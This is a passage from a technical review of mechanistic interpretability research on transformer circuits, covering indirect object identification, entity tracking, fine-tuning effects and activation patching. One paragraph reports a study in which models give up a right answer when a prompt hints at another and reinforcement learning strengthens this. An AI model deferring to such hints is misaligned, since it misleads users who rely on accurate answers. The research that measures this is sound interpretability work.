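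Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, looked for the circuit that produces these answers. In their sentences, the correct name's lead fell from 3.48 logits to 2.12 when the text mentioned Mary twice before the answer, and to 1.23 when it mentioned her three times. The circuits they found for the sentences with extra mentions had every head of the original circuit, plus connections from the extra words. One S-inhibition head divided its attention between the later mentions of Mary and John, which suggests that the model partly inhibits both names.

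Run alone, the original circuit did better on these sentences than the full model, with leads of 2.72 and 3.17 logits. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the ablation. The original circuit includes the duplicate token and induction heads only at the second "John", so switching off everything else removed the signal about the repeated "Mary", and the remaining heads could mark only the wrong answer. Dividing the circuit's lead by the model's gives a faithfulness of 2.59 for the sentences with three mentions of Mary. A circuit can therefore seem to solve a task because the ablation has removed the source of difficulty.

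### A task that uses the same heads to select

The clearest intermediate case comes from GPT-2 Medium, a larger model of the same family. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) compared its circuit for indirect object identification with its circuit for a task about coloured objects. After a worked example, the prompt lists three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and ends with a question about the pencil's colour. The word "pencil" occurs twice, as the repeated name does in indirect object identification, but here the earlier mention shows where the answer is.

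The two circuits begin and end in much the same way. Duplicate token and induction heads find the earlier "pencil", and mover heads copy a colour to the output. In the middle, "content gatherer" heads replace the S-inhibition heads. They attend to the question from the last token and change the mover heads' queries so that the mover heads attend to the right colour. When the researchers blocked the content gatherer heads' attention to the question, accuracy fell to 35%, about chance for three colours. Blocking random heads in the same layers had no effect.

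With the top 2% of heads counted at each stage, 25 of 32 heads (78%) belong to both circuits. By contrast, only 3 of the 18 components that complete the range of years also take part in indirect object identification. Circuits therefore don't always overlap this much, although the figure depends on the cutoff the researchers choose.

In the coloured-objects task, GPT-2 Medium always names one of the three colours, but it names the right one in only 49.6% of cases. The inhibition heads are active, but they spread their attention over all three colours and so give the mover heads no useful signal. To fix this, the researchers made three inhibition heads split their attention equally between the two wrong colours. They did the same with a "negative mover" head, which directly lowers the score of any word it attends to.

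| Heads adjusted | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| none | 49.6% |
| negative mover head | 78.1% |
| three inhibition heads | 81.5% |
| all four | 93.7% |

The adjustment introduced no new errors. On prompts the model had already answered correctly, the mover heads attended less to the wrong colours, as the account from indirect object identification predicts. Part of the gain comes from the negative mover head, which acts on the output, so that part doesn't involve queries.

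The experiment shows that the mover heads respond to an inhibition signal in a new task, and that avoidance works with three candidates if the signal covers both wrong ones. The researchers had to know the right answer to decide which colours to mark, so the experiment doesn't show that the model could produce this signal itself. They suspect that the information about the question arrives too late for the inhibition heads to use it.

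The overlap also shrinks in larger models. Of the ten heads with the strongest direct effect on the output in each task, the two tasks shared five in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. Several of the XL heads still copied words in both tasks, so similar functions can persist when the most important heads differ.

### An inhibition signal that indexes a list

In *Talking Heads*, Merullo and colleagues tested how the inhibition signal in GPT-2 small behaves with more than two candidates. In their "laundry list" task, the text lists between 3 and 20 objects and then repeats all but one in a different order. The model has to name the missing object, which means avoiding all the repeated ones. The S-inhibition heads did attend to all the repeated objects, but accuracy was 64% with three objects and declined as the list grew.

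The researchers then set the signal themselves. When they varied it along a single direction, the name mover attended mostly to the first or last object, and those in between were hard to tell apart. The positional pointer has a similar weakness in the middle of long lists. They also tried 21 values along each of three directions from two S-inhibition heads, or 9,261 combinations, and could then make the name mover attend to any chosen object. Each place in the list had its own region of this three-dimensional space, and the regions became smaller and began to break up at around nine or ten objects.

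When Merullo and colleagues set the inhibition signal to the region for the right answer, accuracy with three objects rose from 64% to 86%. With eight objects it reached about 51%, roughly the unaltered model's accuracy with four. So the signal that turns attention away from a name in one task can select an item by its position in another. They compare this to the binding IDs of Feng and Steinhardt.

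As in the coloured-objects experiment, the researchers supplied the answer's position. The name mover can use this position, but the model seems unable to set it reliably on its own. The task also involves no binding, because the answer is an item in the list rather than something paired with an item.

The removal tag is another kind of intermediate case because it suppresses a word largely regardless of its position. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* reports an unsuccessful search for the heads that use the tag, and concludes that removal differs from known mechanisms. There is no evidence that the tag reaches a later head's query, so only its effect clearly resembles inhibition.

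### Shared parts or only a shared design

No study appears to have shown that the pointer in the box task and the inhibition signal use the same heads or subspace in one model. The two circuits come from different models, so they can't literally share heads. The Llama-7B study didn't test its heads on indirect object identification.

The closest results each fill part of the gap. GPT-2 Medium uses many of the same heads to avoid a name and to select a colour, but different heads produce the intermediate signals. GPT-2 small uses one subspace for both avoidance and indexing, but neither task requires the model to retrieve something bound to a name. CodeLlama-13B uses one subspace for the positions of both described and added objects, but both belong to the same box task.

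*MIB* includes both the position signal and an ordering ID for multiple-choice questions, but does not compare them. It locates the position signal only in GPT-2 small. It studies the ordering ID in Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, where interventions at the best layer had the predicted effect in 91% to 100% of cases. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) reviews earlier work on reuse and concludes that researchers should not presume that reuse will either occur or fail in a new setting.

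A direct test would need a model that performs both tasks well. Researchers could find the directions that encode order in the box task, then shift the activation at the last word of a sentence about Mary and John along those directions. If the heads that copy the name then attended more to the indicated position, the two tasks would share a code for selecting a position. If the heads attended less to it, the tasks would share the code but use it to opposite effect. If their attention didn't change, a common subspace would be unlikely, even if both circuits pass on positional information in the same way.

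## Whether fine-tuning strengthens the pointer

Prakash and colleagues traced the circuit in Llama-7B mainly to learn how fine-tuning changes it. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen dataset. They compared Llama-7B with three fine-tuned versions, two of which were much better at the box task even though they were fine-tuned only on arithmetic. They concluded that fine-tuning enhances the existing mechanism rather than building a new one.

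That conclusion combines three claims: the fine-tuned model uses the same heads, the heads do the same jobs, and the pointer they pass along gets better. Some of these can be true while others are false. A head can stay important while its job changes, and accuracy can rise without any change in the pointer if the model fetches objects more reliably or if other heads interfere less.

### Arithmetic training and the box task

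The three fine-tuned models differ in their training data and in which weights were updated. Vicuna-7B was fine-tuned on conversations that users had shared. Goat-7B was fine-tuned on generated arithmetic problems using LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small additions to them. FLoat-7B was fine-tuned on the same problems with all its weights updated.

Prakash and colleagues first ran the 72 heads of the Llama-7B circuit in each fine-tuned model, replacing every other head's output with its average. They then repeated the whole circuit search in Goat and FLoat, and ran the two new circuits in all four models.

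| Model | Accuracy, full model | Llama-7B circuit, 72 heads | Goat circuit, 175 heads | FLoat circuit, 175 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Goat-7B | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| FLoat-7B | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

The old circuit reproduces almost all of Vicuna's accuracy, but Vicuna's score of 0.67 is indistinguishable from Llama-7B's 0.66, since with 500 prompts each figure has a standard error of about two percentage points. In the two arithmetic models, the old circuit performs better than it did in Llama-7B, but this accounts for less than half of the gain in accuracy from 0.66 to 0.82.

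The gain also seems to depend on the form of the task. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* compared Llama-7B and FLoat on Kim and Schuster's original version, with two worked examples in the prompt. For boxes that no operation had affected, accuracy fell from 97.93% in Llama-7B to 89.33% in FLoat. For boxes whose contents had changed, it rose from 4.34% to 5.85%, and neither model did better than a random baseline. The original wording lets a model answer by matching a phrase, so a better pointer might not help, but that doesn't explain why FLoat did worse.

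The same study found no consistent benefit from mathematical training in other model families. Further training on code did help, most clearly in the DeepSeek models and in Llama 2 with 13 or 70 billion parameters. However, the code datasets were far larger than some of the mathematical ones. The study also measured only the models' answers, so it can't show whether code training improved a pointer.

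### The same heads, with others added

The new circuits contain most of the Llama-7B circuit. Each row of the table gives the number of heads in one group, and the "shared" columns give how many of them are also in that group in Llama-7B.

| Group | Llama-7B | Goat | Shared | FLoat | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, Value Fetchers | 40 | 68 | 27 | 68 | 27 |
| B, Position Transmitters | 7 | 28 | 6 | 29 | 7 |
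| C, Position Detectors | 20 | 40 | 16 | 40 | 15 |
| D, Structure Readers | 5 | 39 | 5 | 38 | 5 |
| Total | 72 | 175 | 54 | 175 | 54 |

In both models, 54 of the 72 original entries (75%) recur, far more than chance would produce. A random choice of 68 of the model's 1,024 heads for group A would include about three of the original 40. Still, a third of the Value Fetchers are missing from group A in each new circuit, so Prakash and colleagues' phrase "approximately a superset" fits the groups that carry position better than the group that fetches the object.

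The size of the new circuits is weaker evidence that fine-tuning added heads, because the researchers chose how many candidate heads to keep before pruning. They kept 90 for Llama-7B and 200 for Goat and FLoat, and pruning then removed 18 and 25 of these, respectively. The Llama-7B search could not have produced a circuit of 175 heads because it started with only 90.

Llama-7B reaches 0.77 with the Goat circuit, 0.11 more than with its own circuit. In Goat, the same switch adds only 0.08. Many of the Goat circuit's extra heads must therefore have been useful before arithmetic training. Switching to the FLoat circuit adds 0.10 in FLoat but only 0.03 in Llama-7B. Training all the weights may have made the FLoat circuit's extra heads more useful, or made them work better together.

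The figure of 0.77 is also higher than the full Llama-7B model's accuracy, so averaging out the remaining heads improves its answers. Prakash and colleagues suspect that some of those heads make the model less likely to choose the right object. If so, a model could achieve much of the improvement from 0.66 to 0.82 by reducing this interference, without changing the pointer.

Comparing lists of heads leaves out the connections between them. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) examined both in other tasks. Fine-tuning added components mainly in middle and later layers, added and removed connections mainly in middle layers, and changed the early layers little. Two circuits can therefore share most of their heads and still route information differently. Goat's new Value Fetchers are consistent with components being added in later layers, since nine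 of them are in the last layer, two layers after the latest head in the Llama-7B circuit.

### Whether the heads keep their jobs

Prakash and colleagues repeated their transplants between texts in each fine-tuned model, using the heads they had selected in Llama-7B. The Value Fetchers still carried the object, and the Position Detectors and Position Transmitters still carried its position.

They also trained new masks on the larger circuits and concluded that the added heads do the same jobs as the old ones, but the masks support this for only some of the heads. In Llama-7B, the position test had selected 5 of 7 Position Transmitters and 14 of 20 Position Detectors. In Goat it selected 15 of 28 and 18 of 40, and in FLoat 13 of 29 and 22 of 40. After fine-tuning, more heads carry position, but the tests didn't establish any job for about half of the heads in these groups.

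Five heads that the search classed as Value Fetchers in Llama-7B (head 13 in layer 14, heads 13 and 18 in layer 15, and heads 3 and 28 in layer 18) are among Goat's Position Transmitters, and one of them is also a Position Transmitter in FLoat. This may only mean that a head can influence both the answer and a later head's query, and that the search happened to classify it differently. But it makes the boundary between pointing and fetching less clear than the group names suggest.

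Removing whole groups of heads shows that the position signal remains necessary after fine-tuning. Without its Position Transmitters, Goat answers 13% of prompts correctly and FLoat 15%, about chance for seven objects. Without its Value Fetchers, Goat still answers 41% correctly and FLoat 51%, compared with 19% for Llama-7B. Heads outside the circuit can apparently take over some of the fetching, but little can replace the position signal.

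### Copying outputs from one model into another

To find out which step had improved, Prakash and colleagues introduced cross-model activation patching. They ran the same prompt through Llama-7B and a fine-tuned model, then replaced the output of a group of heads in Llama-7B with the output of the same heads in the fine-tuned model. The rest of Llama-7B ran as usual. Patching improved Llama-7B's answers, so the two models evidently encode information in similar ways, which the method requires.

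Replacing the Value Fetchers' outputs raised Llama-7B's accuracy to that of the fine-tuned models. Replacing the Position Transmitters' outputs also raised accuracy substantially, but by less. The researchers inferred that the fine-tuned models send a better position signal and hold a better representation of the object.

The Value Fetcher result is weak evidence about where the improvement comes from. The Value Fetchers' outputs already contain the name of an object, so they reflect everything that earlier parts of the fine-tuned model did to find it. Suppose that Goat's Value Fetchers had exactly the same weights as Llama-7B's and that only the pointer had improved. They would read from the right object more often, and copying their outputs into Llama-7B would still give it the full gain. The outcome would be the same if the pointer were unchanged and the fetching had improved.

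The Position Transmitters provide a better test because Llama-7B's own Value Fetchers have to use the signal they deliver. If accuracy rises, the imported signal must lead those heads to the right object more often. This test provides the study's strongest evidence that arithmetic training improves a pointer. It doesn't show which weights cause the improvement, since the signal also depends on the Position Detectors and the MLPs before them, but the claim doesn't depend on knowing that.

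Even so, the experiment can't show what kind of pointer improved. Both models read the same text, in which a positional and a reflexive pointer lead to the same object. Distinguishing them requires texts where they lead to different objects, like those of Gur-Arieh and colleagues. The Position Transmitters' outputs may contain a better reflexive pointer along with the position, or instead of a better position signal. If the five reclassified heads were among those transplanted from Goat, the transplant may also have transferred some information about the object's name.

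The transplants between texts measure position more directly, and their results are mixed. Of the three fine-tuned models, only FLoat showed an improvement over Llama-7B in how reliably the heads selected in Llama-7B moved the answer to the marked place. In Goat, these heads were about as reliable as in Llama-7B. Fetching the object improved in all three models, by up to 20% in Goat. These tests cover only heads from the original circuit, so Goat's additional Position Transmitters could still have strengthened its signal.

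Recent work on the method supports this cautious reading:

- *Weight Patching* (2026) treats activation patching between models as a way to see where a signal flows once some component has written it. To find the source, the study transfers weights instead.
- *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) shows that patching one place at a time can miss interactions. In 171 of 185 runs on GPT-2 small and two Qwen models, the expected interaction was over ten times more visible when both places changed together. The gains from the Position Transmitters and the Value Fetchers therefore can't simply be added or subtracted to divide up the credit.
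- *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) gives an example in which the obvious code was not what had improved. Copying a fine-tuned model's coordinates in the planes of interest into the base model raised accuracy only from 36.3% to 37.3%. Copying a small number of directions in which the two models' activations differed raised it to 73.0%.

The last result suggests a more specific version of the Llama-7B experiment, in which researchers would copy only the directions that encode order from Goat's Position Transmitters. If accuracy rose as much as it did with the full outputs, the position code itself would have improved, but if it hardly rose, the benefit would come from other information in these heads' outputs.

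### Training GPT-2 small to identify indirect objects

Arithmetic training improved the box task indirectly. In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025) trained GPT-2 small directly on the task they were studying, indirect object identification. They used 6,360 sentences such as "When Mark and Rebecca went to the garden, Mark gave flowers to Rebecca", and searched for the circuit again after different numbers of epochs, or passes through the data.

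The table gives the lead, which is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the repeated name. The last column compares the new circuit with the original heads alone, both run in the trained model.

| Epochs | Lead, full model | Lead, new circuit | Difference made by added heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.55 | – | – |
| 1 | 6.32 | 6.22 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 11.56 | 11.50 | 2.20 |
| 10 | 15.51 | 15.26 | 1.48 |
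| 25 | 19.47 | 19.45 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 26.83 | 26.65 | 0.41 |

The original heads account for most of the increase. After three epochs, the added heads make a difference of 2.20 out of 11.50, and after 100 epochs only 0.41 out of 26.65. The added heads are the same kinds as the original ones. A few backup heads became regular name movers. The direct contribution of one of them, head 10.10, rose from 0.4 to 1.8 logits.

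In this case, training on the task preserved both the heads and their functions. More general training had much less effect. GPT-2 models that other developers had fine-tuned on instructions, mathematical papers and Wikipedia text had leads of 5.39, 4.50 and 3.46, respectively. A model trained for one epoch on children's stories mixed with the full set of name sentences reached 13.51, probably because of the name sentences.

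### A better pointer or a louder output

GPT-2 small already preferred the right name in 99.3% of cases before training, so a lead of 26.83 is a smaller improvement than it looks. A lead of 3.55 logits makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one, and a lead of 11.56 makes it about 100,000 times as likely, but the answer is the same in both cases. Training on the next word keeps favouring a larger lead even after the model gets the answer right, because a more confident right answer lowers the loss.

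The lead can grow in two ways. Suppose a single name mover produces it:

lead = c·(a_Mary − a_John)

Here a_Mary and a_John are the shares of attention that the head gives to each name, and c is how strongly it writes what it reads. A better inhibition signal widens the gap between the two shares. Larger output weights increase c, which makes the answer more confident without changing how the head distributes its attention.

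The gap in attention can't exceed 1, which limits how much a better signal could contribute. For a wider gap alone to explain the rise from 3.55 to 11.56, the gap would have had to start at 0.31 or less, and for the rise to 26.83, at 0.13 or less. The real model has several name movers and other contributing heads, so these aren't estimates for GPT-2 small, but they show why growth over 100 epochs is unlikely to come only from better attention.

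Chhabra and colleagues found signs of both kinds of change. After training, name mover 9.9 gave less attention to the repeated name and wrote the right name more strongly. The negative name movers, which lower the right name's score, also became stronger. That looks more like a general increase in the strength of the circuit's outputs, because better use of position can't fully explain why these heads became stronger.

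The clearest evidence that fine-tuning improves attention comes from a variant of cross-model patching. The researchers copied only the attention patterns from the fine-tuned model into the original, head by head, and kept the original values and output weights. The lead rose for the heads in the original circuit. A pattern determines only where a head reads, so stronger outputs can't have caused this increase directly. But a name mover's pattern depends on the inhibition signal and on the head's own query and key weights, and the test can't show which of these improved.

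Other measurements are harder to interpret. Removing a group of heads changed the lead more in the fine-tuned model than in the original, and the researchers infer that each group had become more effective. But if the name movers write three times as strongly, an unchanged inhibition signal will also have about three times the effect on the lead. The researchers also define the lead as an average over the training sentences, so some of its growth over 100 epochs may come from the model's familiarity with them.

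The pointer's strength affects which item the model retrieves. With seven objects, a scaled score of 2 for the right one and 0 for the others gives the right object 55% of the attention, and doubling the signal raises its share to 90%. Doubling the final scores of all the words would leave their ranking unchanged. Greater confidence in the same answers therefore could not have produced the rise in accuracy on Llama-7B from 0.66 to 0.82.

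A harder test of GPT-2 small would leave room for accuracy to improve. One option is the texts that repeat both names, on which the original model made many more errors. If the fine-tuned model made fewer errors on them, and its name movers attended more to the correct name, the evidence that training improved the inhibition signal would be much stronger.

### Damage and recovery

Chhabra and colleagues also trained GPT-2 small on sentences with wrong endings. In one set, the last word was the repeated name, as in "Mark gave flowers to Mark". After five epochs, the lead fell from 3.55 to −11.06, so the model strongly preferred the repeated name.

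The change was mostly in heads of the original circuit. The name movers now copied the repeated name, and the negative name movers, which had lowered the score of the correct name, now lowered the score of the repeated one. The S-inhibition heads lost almost all their influence, and removing them made no significant difference.

In another set, the last word was a name that didn't occur in the sentence, such as "Stephanie". After three epochs, the S-inhibition heads turned the name movers' attention away from both names instead of just the repeated one, and the name movers stopped copying the right name. Although the mechanism had largely broken down, the right answer in one prompt, "Mary", still had the highest logit, at 21.70, followed by 21.40 for "Elizabeth", which the prompt never mentioned.

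These experiments show that fine-tuning can change what a head does even if the head stays in the circuit. Whether the head keeps its original function depends on whether the new data still require it. Training on arithmetic problems did not penalise Llama-7B for using position to find objects, whereas training on the wrong endings directly penalised GPT-2 small for avoiding the repeated name.

When the researchers retrained the damaged models on correct sentences for three to five epochs, the original functions came back. Name mover 9.9 again copied the right name, and more strongly than before any training. The new circuits reproduced 95% and 96% of the models' performance. The damaged models had not been using the old mechanism before this retraining. Their weights may have kept traces of it, or retraining may have found the same solution again because most of the network still suited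 it.

### When training adds or replaces a mechanism

A model can also answer better by changing how it retrieves answers. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, tracked this change in a transformer with 37.8 million parameters that they trained from scratch. Each program has 16 lines that each assign a number or another variable to a variable, followed by a line that queries the value of one variable. To answer, the model may have to follow a chain such as w = j, j = k, k = 2, while ignoring similar chains that lead elsewhere.

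The model learned in three phases. At first it learned only to answer with a number, and it was right about 12% of the time. It then learned to give the number in the first or second line, which raised accuracy to 56% because long chains usually begin near the top. Later it learned to follow the chains, and accuracy rose above 99.9%.

Wu and colleagues conclude that the general mechanism builds on the early shortcuts and overrides them when necessary. Their interventions support this for answers in the first line. Replacing the last token's state after the first layers changed the model's answer in over 80% of these cases throughout training, so the shortcut was still active at the end. For answers in the second line, however, the model used the shortcut only early in training, even though it learned both shortcuts from the same data.

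The experiment shows that training can add a general method to a positional rule, but no positional pointer improves at any stage. The first-line shortcut always reads from the same place, whichever variable the question names. In the later mechanism, heads mostly copy the number itself from one line of the chain to the next (value composition).

In *Seeing to Generalize*, Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026) trained a model on lists of coloured shapes and found a positional pointer in it. Each text lists pairs such as "red circle" and "green triangle", then links each shape to an item, and ends with a question about which item goes with red. After training on text alone, the model located the position of "red" in the first list. It also tagged each shape in the second list with that shape's position in the first, then matched the two positions at the last token.

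This worked perfectly for lists of up to eight pairs, the longest in training, but poorly for longer ones. The researchers then trained the model on images of the shapes, and afterwards on a mix of 20% images and 80% text. No training example contained more than eight shapes. In separate versions, they inserted filler tokens that the model couldn't attend to, which spread the pairs over a wider range of positions.

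| Training | Accuracy on longer text lists | Main way of retrieving the item |
|---|---|---|
| text | 37.2% | position |
| text with filler | 57.5% | position, with some use of names |
| text, then images, then both | 69.5% | names |
| text, images and filler | 83.6% | names |

The last column is based on the transplants that Gur-Arieh and colleagues developed to tell the mechanisms apart. After training on images, the model copied the colour onto the shape's token and matched items by content, which corresponds to the lexical mechanism. The researchers argue that a positional rule stops working because a shape's place in an image carries no useful information. Because the final training mix still contained images, the experiment doesn't show how long the model would keep using the new method if it were trained on text alone.

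Accuracy nearly doubled here because the model relied less on its positional pointer. With filler, however, accuracy rose by 20 percentage points while the model still relied mainly on position. More varied positions in training may have made the pointer itself more robust, although the model's greater use of names could explain some of the gain.

Buzeta and colleagues looked for the same shift in released Qwen models by comparing each language model with its vision-language version. The ratio of lexical to positional retrieval was higher in the vision-language model every time:

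| Generation | Language model | Vision-language model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2 | 1.383 | 1.499 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 1.218 | 1.282 |
| Qwen 3 | 1.819 | 2.463 |

The shift is small in the first two generations and clear only in Qwen 3. These pairs differ in more than exposure to images, so the controlled experiment is better evidence for the cause. The ratios may depend on the task and the layer, since Enouen and Galhotra found that position was the strongest of the three pointers in every fully rotary model they tested, including one from the Qwen2.5 family.

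These results suggest that a gain in accuracy may not mean that fine-tuning strengthened the pointer. Prakash and colleagues did not measure how arithmetic training changed the balance between positional and reflexive pointers, so Goat and FLoat could have improved partly because they rely less on position.

### Stronger signals in circuits that already exist

Two studies from 2026 examined whether fine-tuning strengthens existing mechanisms in other tasks. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) studied why language models give up a right answer when the prompt contains a hint such as "I think the answer is B". In several models, much of this behaviour comes from a few attention heads that exist before the model is trained as an assistant. The final stage of training, reinforcement learning, increased the effect of hints in 12 of 13 comparisons.

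To explain the increase, the researchers compared Tulu-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B before and after reinforcement learning. Within each model, they ran each version with the other version's attention patterns in six middle layers. In either direction, this moved the effect of hints 61% to 73% of the way to the other version's level. In a follow-up control, none of 20 random sets of six layers per model moved it as much as 30% of the way, although an earlier control in Tulu had failed the researchers' preset criterion.

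The task involves no binding, but it shows how training can change a circuit by changing where heads read. The six layers lie just below the heads that attend to the suggested letter. In another experiment, Gupta and colleagues took a trained assistant model and replaced the query and output weights of those heads, and of the heads that write the answer, with the originals. The model's behaviour hardly changed. So heads can behave differently after training because their input has changed. The same may be true of the Value Fetchers in Goat and FLoat, whose better outputs don't prove that their own weights improved.

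A signal can get stronger without training. Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, gave models examples of three-token patterns and had them complete a new one. The third token repeats either the first (ABA) or the second (ABB), so the model must infer from the examples which position to copy. An earlier study had found three groups of attention heads for this task: one represents the tokens as variables, one identifies the pattern, and one retrieves the token.

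Gemma-2-2B's accuracy was 17% on ABA patterns with one example and 99% across both patterns with ten. The most important heads stayed largely the same as examples were added, but their effect grew by up to eight times. Copying the activity of all three groups of heads from a ten-example prompt into a one-example prompt raised accuracy from 17% to 88%. Copying only the retrieval heads' activity raised it to 67%.

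The middle group's signal also behaves like a pointer. When the prompt contained no examples, copying in the activity of the middle and retrieval heads from ABA examples made the model repeat the first token, while copying it from ABB examples made the model repeat the second. In Llama 3.1-8B, the middle group's activity worked about as well when it came from a prompt with entirely different tokens, so it must have carried the rule rather than the answer. In Gemma-2-2B and Qwen 3-4B, part of the effect depended on the two prompts sharing tokens.

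Wessel also took a vector built from the activity of heads in the circuit and added it to a prompt without examples. Accuracy on ABA patterns rose from 1% to 86%, but only to 13% when the retrieval heads were switched off. A stronger signal for where to look helps little unless later heads can use it. The weights never changed, so low accuracy in a base model can mean that a working circuit receives too weak a signal. That would fit Llama-7B's improvement when its own Value Fetchers received the position signal from a fine-tuned model.

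### Which claims hold for which training

The evidence for the three claims varies with the model and the training data.

| Model and training | Same heads | Same jobs | Better pointer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B, conversations (Vicuna) | yes | yes, for the heads tested | no sign of it |
| Llama-7B, arithmetic (Goat and FLoat) | mostly, with others added | yes for the main groups, unknown for many added heads | probably, but of uncertain kind |
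| GPT-2 small, correct name sentences | yes, with a few added | mostly | attention improved, but much of the larger lead may be louder output |
| GPT-2 small, wrong endings | mostly | no | no |
| Small transformer, images after text | not established | no, from position to names | no, the model relies on it less |

The claim that fine-tuning reuses existing heads has the broadest support. These heads keep their functions when the new data leave the old task intact or train it directly, but not when the data contradict it. The best evidence that fine-tuning strengthens the pointer itself is that Llama-7B answers more questions correctly when given position signals from Goat or FLoat, its arithmetic-trained versions. This evidence is limited to one family of models and one simplified task.
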